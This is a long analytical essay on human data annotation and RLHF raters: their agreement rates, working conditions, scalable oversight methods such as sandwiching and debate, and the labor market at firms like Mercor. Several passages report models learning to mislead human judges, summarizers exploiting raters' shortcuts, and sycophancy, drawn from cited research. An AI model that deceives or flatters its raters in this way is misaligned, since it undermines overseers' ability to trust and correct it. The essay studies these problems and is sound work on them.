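Dzieza reports that OpenAI researchers training a model to summarize text agreed only 60 percent of the time that a summary was good. The figure, from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), actually measures how often the researchers agreed on the best of four outputs. Guessing would have produced 25 percent agreement, so 60 percent is nearly half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing produces 50 percent agreement, it would be only a fifth of the way.

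InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If they were choosing between two answers, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, so 73 percent is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The reward model predicted the choices of raters outside its training data about 70 percent of the time, nearly as often as raters agreed with each other.

Dzieza leaves out a more worrying finding from the 2019 paper. The researchers agreed with the labelers they had hired through Scale only 46 percent of the time on summaries, and 38 percent when judging how positive a text was. After 60,000 comparisons, the summarizing models mostly copied whole sentences from the original, and the labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

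### From working conditions to the model

A bad working condition can only affect a chatbot if it changes the ratings and the changed ratings then change the model. Wen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that changed ratings change the model. The evidence that working conditions change ratings is patchier, and none of the studies here follows a working condition from the job to a finished chatbot.

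Of the possible causes of raters' mistakes, time limits have the best evidence. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a 5,000-word story. They were right 49 percent of the time, while teams without a time limit had scored about 94 percent in earlier research. Different people took the two tests, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. More time doesn't always solve the problem, though. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Wen and colleagues kept their time limits fixed, so their study doesn't show whether judges with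 more time would have resisted the misleading answers.

Paying raters per example plausibly makes this worse. Casper and colleagues point out that it gives raters a reason to cut corners, but they don't measure how often raters do.

There is less evidence about raters' expertise. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip tasks they weren't qualified to judge, although some used a translation service to rate simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Most of the US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported poor training, which probably makes ratings worse, but the survey didn't test the ratings.

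Raters agree less when the criteria are unclear. Glaese and colleagues had raters judge conversations with a chatbot they later trained into Sparrow. When they asked whether the chatbot had said anything harmful, agreement was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they asked about specific rules, agreement on whether it had broken any of them was 0.53 for the same conversations. Clear criteria can also teach a chatbot the wrong lesson. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

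Dzieza's evidence on cultural distance comes from Surge, which relabeled a Google collection of Reddit posts sorted by emotion. Google had removed the context and sent the posts to workers in India. Surge's staff, who knew American internet culture, found 30 percent of the labels wrong, including "love" for "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." The examples are convincing, but the percentage comes from Surge, which has a commercial interest in relabeling. The missing context may also explain some of the errors, and the relabeling does not show what happened to any model trained on the data. The effect of raters on a chatbot's politics is also uncertain. ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and about half of the raters OpenAI reported working with were Filipino or Bangladeshi, but Casper and colleagues say the exact cause of the bias remains unclear.

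Dzieza's article ends with a Kenyan annotator who used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes. When they spoke, ChatGPT was rating another chatbot's answers on seven criteria, and the annotator said he got high marks for quality. He was one person, but *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated, from keystroke records and a program that recognizes machine-written text, that 33 to 46 percent of workers on a Mechanical Turk summarizing task had used a language model. That figure can't be applied to raters like Anna, because chatbots summarize easily and the study did not cover rating. If many raters did use chatbots this way, the developer would be paying for human judgment and getting another model's preferences, including any bias toward confident prose.

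### When the rater can't see the error

Early language models often produced gibberish, so raters could easily spot bad output. As models improve, their mistakes become harder to see. Google launched its chatbot Bard with a confident false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope that nobody caught in time. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of judging a model's work when its errors become too hard for people to notice. OpenAI's John Schulman said in a 2023 talk that labelers were finding it "really hard" to keep up with the models.

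One remedy is to let AI help the rater. Anthropic and Surge tested this in the study by Bowman and colleagues, using a design they call sandwiching. The researchers pick a task where a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers check those answers against the experts'. The experiment used 100 questions about long stories, with the five-minute limit, and 100 specialized questions from a test called MMLU. Participants could question a chatbot that was often wrong.

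On the stories, people alone scored 49 percent, the best version of the model alone scored 67 percent, and people working with the model averaged 77 percent. On the exam questions, the figures were 57, 66 and 75 percent. Participants asked the model for a quotation they could look up in the story, or restarted the conversation and reworded the question to see whether the answer changed.

These results are encouraging but modest. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out the best participant in each group because that person outperformed the model without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible for someone supervising a model on an unsolved problem. The group was still wrong on 19 percent of the exam questions it was most confident about.

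Wen and colleagues used the same collection of stories and questions, and their judges got worse. One likely reason is that Bowman's participants could question the model, while Wen's could only read a finished argument. The models, time limits and number of options also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. An automatic method that had spotted deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly did little better than chance on the programs in Wen's study.

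Debate is the other remedy in Dzieza's article. Two AIs argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a person decides which is right. This could help if judging a flaw is easier than finding one. But a debater assigned the wrong answer still has an incentive to persuade, so the method depends on true arguments being easier to defend. Early evidence on simpler versions was mixed. Glaese and colleagues report that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries, but that in another experiment, reading explanations did not make people more accurate.

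Dzieza mentions a small debate among the Sparrow researchers. A user had asked Sparrow to help find a boyfriend, and Sparrow replied in part that it was "clearly not a male." One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it had not, and the first agreed. Another then noticed that Sparrow had implied that it had a gender itself. Several experts needed a discussion to judge this short exchange, while Anna spent all day judging exchanges alone.

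### Worker and overseer

Writers on AI ethics and writers on AI safety both study people like Anna, but they worry about different things. Milagros Miceli studies annotation as work, and she describes people having to reduce complex realities to something a machine can read. Dzieza quotes her on the shirt instructions and cites her on the disarray of instructions across the industry. From this point of view, a bad label often points to a problem with the task the annotator was given.

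Casper and colleagues treat raters as part of a safety system and list ways they can fail, including fatigue, bias, handing the work to a chatbot and deliberately poisoning the data. They separate the problems that better methods could fix from those that RLHF can't overcome. Mistakes from haste or carelessness belong in the first group, and higher pay, more time and clearer instructions might reduce them. The second group includes tasks that are too hard for people to judge and models that learn to mislead raters. Treating raters well would still be right, but it would not solve the problems in the second group.

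The two concerns often lead to the same recommendation, such as paying people for the time it takes to check an answer, but they can also conflict. DeepMind limited how much distressing material it collected for Sparrow and let raters skip tasks without penalty. Glaese and colleagues think the resulting lack of data is one reason Sparrow did not get better at following some rules, including those against stereotypes and insults. Veselovsky and colleagues caught workers using chatbots partly by recording their keystrokes, and noyb's French complaint against Scale includes an objection to logging keyboard input.

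## Whether AI will stop needing annotators

Dzieza argues that annotation changes form but "is never really finished", because wider use of AI, for instance to give legal or medical advice, keeps producing edge cases for people to sort.

For the last point he relies on Erik Duhaime, chief executive of Centaur Labs, which sells medical annotation. Duhaime saw radiologists' work being split up, although engineers had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. In his hypothetical example, an AI can spot a cancer only in one type of image from one type of machine, so one person checks the input, another checks the result, and a second AI writes a report for someone else to read. Dzieza compares this to the typewriter, which ended the drudgery of handwriting but generated so much correspondence that offices hired typists. The comparison slightly weakens his case, because word processors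 later eliminated most typists' jobs.

Dzieza contrasts annotation with what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which Dzieza summarizes as jobs without a purpose that should be automated but survive through bureaucracy, status or inertia. Annotation has a purpose, even if the worker doesn't know what it is, and it still requires a person, although people want to automate it and often think they already have. This helps explain why buyers treat annotators as temporary. It also means that annotation jobs should be unusually insecure, since nobody has a reason to keep an annotator once a model can do the task.

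### What the Uber crash shows about edge cases

Dzieza illustrates edge cases with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. He writes that the car was programmed to avoid cyclists and pedestrians but "didn't know what to make of" someone walking a bike across the street.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away, but never identified her as a pedestrian. Streetsblog USA (2019) reported that the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which prevented it from predicting her path.

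So far this fits Dzieza's account, but McCausland (2019) reported in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk* that the software could classify something as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. People often cross streets between crosswalks, so the failure was due more to a bad design decision than to a rare situation. More labeled footage would not have helped while that restriction remained.

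By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, its braking system could no longer prevent one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only soften a crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car.

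The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Dzieza is right that the software failed to recognize Herzberg, but he leaves out most of the explanation for her death. The crash is good evidence that AI systems fail in situations their designers didn't plan for, but much weaker evidence that such failures create work for annotators. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The revision may have included new labels, but Uber also had to change the design, and it made Volvo's safety systems available again.

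### The case for needing fewer people

In the first half of 2023, Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, tweeted that AI labs would soon spend as many billions of dollars on human data as on computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that data needs would fall as AI improved. Both had a financial interest in the question, Wang as a seller of data and Altman as a buyer. They could also both be right, because a developer might need fewer examples to teach each skill but try to teach many more skills and pay experts more for each example.

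Altman's side had some evidence even then. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaced many human ratings of whether answers were harmful with a model's ratings. Researchers wrote a list of principles and had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then trained it on the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fit a principle, and these picks helped train the reward model. Anthropic still used human comparisons to judge whether answers were helpful.

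Developers also began training models on text written by GPT-4. Dzieza cites a paper warning about this, evidently *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by Gudibande and colleagues. They trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT, and crowd workers rated these models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's. But targeted tests showed that the smaller models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and gained little of its accuracy. Data companies also worry about model collapse, in which models gradually degrade as they train on AI-written data.

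Verifiable rewards avoid much of this problem because a program checks the output instead of a human rater, so the model isn't rewarded for sounding confident. The model attempts a coding problem many times, a computer runs each attempt against a set of tests, and reinforcement learning makes the successful approaches more likely. The same method works for math problems with known answers. In his 2026 follow-up, Dzieza credits automatic checks with giving models "genuine competence" at software, at a time when training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful.

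This greatly reduces the labor behind each judgment. If an expert charges $100 for a programming problem with tests, and the model attempts it 1,000 times, each verdict costs 10 cents in human labor, compared with about $1 for a basic preference in 2023. But someone still has to supply problems with checkable answers. Once every attempt at a problem passes, every attempt earns the same reward and the model can learn nothing more from it, so developers need harder problems.

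Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that such training makes human data more important. They estimate that data labeling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for the final training runs of leading models. This supports Wang less than it appears to, because they compare the estimated revenue of major labeling companies with the cost of the final runs of only six models, leaving out the experiments that preceded those runs and the cost of building data centers.

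Their two case studies have a similar weakness. For the model MiniMax-M1, they multiply 140,000 training samples by an assumed $100 each to get $14 million, 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing. The developer may have got many of those samples from another model for much less. Their work supports the claim that human data is a large expense, but not the claim that spending on it has caught up with spending on computing as a whole.

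### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk, the site whose workers had labeled ImageNet, on September 30, 2026. AI is the obvious explanation, because the site was for work that computers couldn't do, and by then they were learning to do it.

Amazon didn't give that explanation. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) quotes a notice in which the company said only that it had decided to close the site "following an assessment". Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) cover outstanding payments, refunds and tax documents, but don't give a reason for the closure.

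Krista Pawloski, who started working on the site in 2008 and later became an organizer there, blames neglect. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an opinion piece for In These Times, she writes that Amazon had been "quietly divesting for years" while Outlier, Mercor, Prolific and others took its business. She also told CNBC that some insurance and travel companies still relied on the site and were scrambling to replace it, which suggests that they, at least, still needed the work done.

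AI probably contributed all the same. Models can now do much of the simple labeling and transcription that the site sold, and customers had less reason to pay for human answers if workers were getting them from a chatbot. The closure of one open marketplace for cheap tasks fits Dzieza's prediction that the work would change form, but it doesn't show how much of the lost work went to software and how much to rival platforms.

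### Rubrics, ideal answers and stumpers

A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether advertising copy or a financial analysis is good. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. A lawyer writing one for a question about ending a lease might give points for naming the right statute, stating the notice period and not inventing any cases. Graders can then score many answers against the same list.

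Dzieza describes several jobs built around these checklists, or rubrics. Some people write them, and others grade them or use them to grade answers. Still others write a "golden output", the ideal answer, or a "reasoning trace", an account of each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Often the customer wants only tasks that its model can't yet do, so workers also have to write "stumpers", prompts that the model fails on.

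In some projects, which the vendor Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants or lawyers gets its own email accounts and calendars and role-plays a business, such as a mining company deciding whether to move into data centers. The team produces a hundred or more documents, sometimes over several 16-hour days. Another team uses the documents to stump a model and writes new rubrics for whatever the model got wrong.

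Rubrics make judgments more consistent, but judging open-ended work still takes more than adding up points. A model could earn every point on the lawyer's list and still give bad advice about something the lawyer hadn't thought to include. Finding such gaps creates more work for experts, so Dzieza's argument about edge cases also applies to this newer kind of annotation.

### Mercor and the people working for it

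Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers across the industry for a follow-up that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. Most of the rubric writers in it worked for Mercor. Three 19-year-olds, Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with tech companies through AI-run job interviews. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it switched to that business. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

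A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya joined Mercor after AI had automated much of the content marketing she hoped to do. An AI called Melvin interviewed her on camera. On her first project, she wrote prompts, ideal responses and checklists, and she enjoyed the work and was well paid. Mercor paused the project after two days and soon canceled it. A later project was almost the same but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to write prompts that the model failed to answer well, in the same amount of time.

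Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed reported this pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. Software called Insightful tracked work to the second, and Mercor could deduct time it classed as "unproductive". Chris, who had lost television work to ChatGPT, saw people admit on Slack that they had exceeded a target time and then disappear from the project the next day. He began switching Insightful off and working unpaid to read instructions and finish tasks. A retail expert whose target fell from eight hours per task to three and a half also switched it off, and then asked chatbots how to write a prompt that would defeat them. Companies say they need the software to count hours and stop people from using AI, but in her case the deadlines it enforced seem to have encouraged AI use.

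The best-documented pay cut came on a project for Meta, in which about 5,000 workers tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In early November 2025 Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", and removed the workers from Slack. Soon afterward it invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour, 24 percent less, on a project called Nova. That rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. One supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire from those states for the project but that people already working on it could stay.

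Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this was "project based contract work" that could pause or end at any time as a client's needs changed. She said many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. Her reply describes the contracts fairly but doesn't explain why pay for identical work fell by $5 an hour. Some workers did well out of the contracts, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

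As on Remotasks, much of the instability comes from the way developers buy data. A lab pauses a project while it tests how each batch affects its model, and may then ask for something slightly different. If new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original price becomes too low, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster.

One linguist, by contrast, lost his work because the models became hard to stump. He had written rubrics steadily for a year, but by late 2025 the models found the right papers whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, his colleagues' output fell too, and the project ended. He had been out of work for five months when Dzieza spoke to him. In 2023 Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had argued that AI would always need human monitors, and one of his examples was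 that GPT-4 couldn't pick out the adjectives in a text.

### Is expert work drying up?

The linguist's experience could be an early sign of what will happen to every kind of expert, but sales figures so far suggest that demand for human contractors is still growing. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that annualized revenue from AI training at Handshake, originally a job site for college graduates, has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. This is a gross figure that projects recent sales over a full year, so it could fall quickly if a large customer left.

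People still do ordinary rating too. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who were reviewing real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI in September. They read a user's prompt, summarize what the person wants, then rate and critique several possible replies. One aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, which a program can't easily check. The job is similar to Anna's work on Sparrow in 2023, but these conversations come from the public, and many of the users probably don't know that anyone may read them. OpenAI said it filters out personal information first but acknowledged that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

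Advertised pay is high for some experts. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 in both mathematics and science and in safety testing. The typical rate in a profession depended heavily on the platform, partly because platforms recruit in different countries:

| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour |
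|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

The best offers have risen a great deal since 2023, when Scale was advertising $45 an hour for law. But listings don't show how many people get the work or how many paid hours it lasts. They are an especially poor guide in this business because recruiting too many contractors costs a vendor almost nothing. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) likewise found in October that rates could exceed $150 an hour while even elite workers remained expendable.

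### Demand, change and job security

The evidence through late 2026 supports Dzieza's view that companies will keep buying human data, at least for the next few years. Altman's prediction hasn't come true for the market as a whole, though it fits what happened to the linguist's project. But the sales figures don't measure how many people do the work. Ignoring the vendor's share, $1 million buys about 333,000 hours at the $3 an hour Victor earned, but only about 11,000 at $90 an hour, so spending could keep growing while the number of workers fell. Spending would probably fall too if models could reliably judge open-ended work, because they could then write and apply the rubrics themselves.

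Dzieza's claim that the work changes form has held up best. In well-paid work, rubrics and simulated companies have replaced clothing labels and simple preferences. The change is less complete than it appears from the job advertisements, since thousands of people were still tagging Instagram videos in late 2025.

Any one worker's job is much less likely to last. In 2023 Sonam Jindal of the Partnership on AI told Dzieza that the industry should value annotation as "real jobs" that would be around for a while. The jobs have lasted, but often different people do them. Automation isn't always the reason a worker loses one. Mercor canceled Katya's first project within days, far too soon for a model to have learned her skills, and someone at a different vendor might have been doing similar work the following week. The linguist's case is more worrying for experts, because no change in scheduling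 or management would have brought his project back.

### Acemoglu's weavers and bargaining over data

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who studies automation, told Dzieza that these professionals remind him of weavers. Before the industrial revolution, weavers were self-employed artisans who controlled their own time, "like the labor aristocracy". When weaving machines arrived, the weavers had to take factory jobs with longer hours, lower pay and close supervision. The machines took over much of their craft, but also let the owners organize work in a way that gave them all the power, until unions and regulation limited it.

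The comparison works well for Chris, who went from drafting television episodes to having software time him by the second. It works less well for the linguist, because a factory needed weavers to run its machines every day, whereas a lab that has learned what it can from a linguist may not need another.

Acemoglu fears a race to the bottom in which each professional sells their data before someone else can undercut them. He proposes "unionlike organizations" that would have some form of collective ownership of data, backed by new law, so that companies couldn't play workers off against one another. For example, if all linguists refused to write rubrics for less than a certain rate, a lab couldn't turn down one linguist and hire another for less.

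Such an organization would have to act early, because experts have much less to bargain with once a lab has bought their data and trained a model on it. It would also have to operate across borders. Glenn Danas, a lawyer at Clarkson, which is suing Mercor, points out that Uber drivers can organize in the city where they work, while a data company can recruit wherever people will accept lower pay. That is a serious obstacle for Instagram taggers but a smaller one for American lawyers, whose knowledge of American law is harder to find abroad. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that confidentiality agreements prevent workers from proving what they have done and so from demanding what they are worth. The law Acemoglu wants would therefore have to let annotators describe their work, and would probably need to protect independent contractors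 from antitrust claims when they agree on a price.
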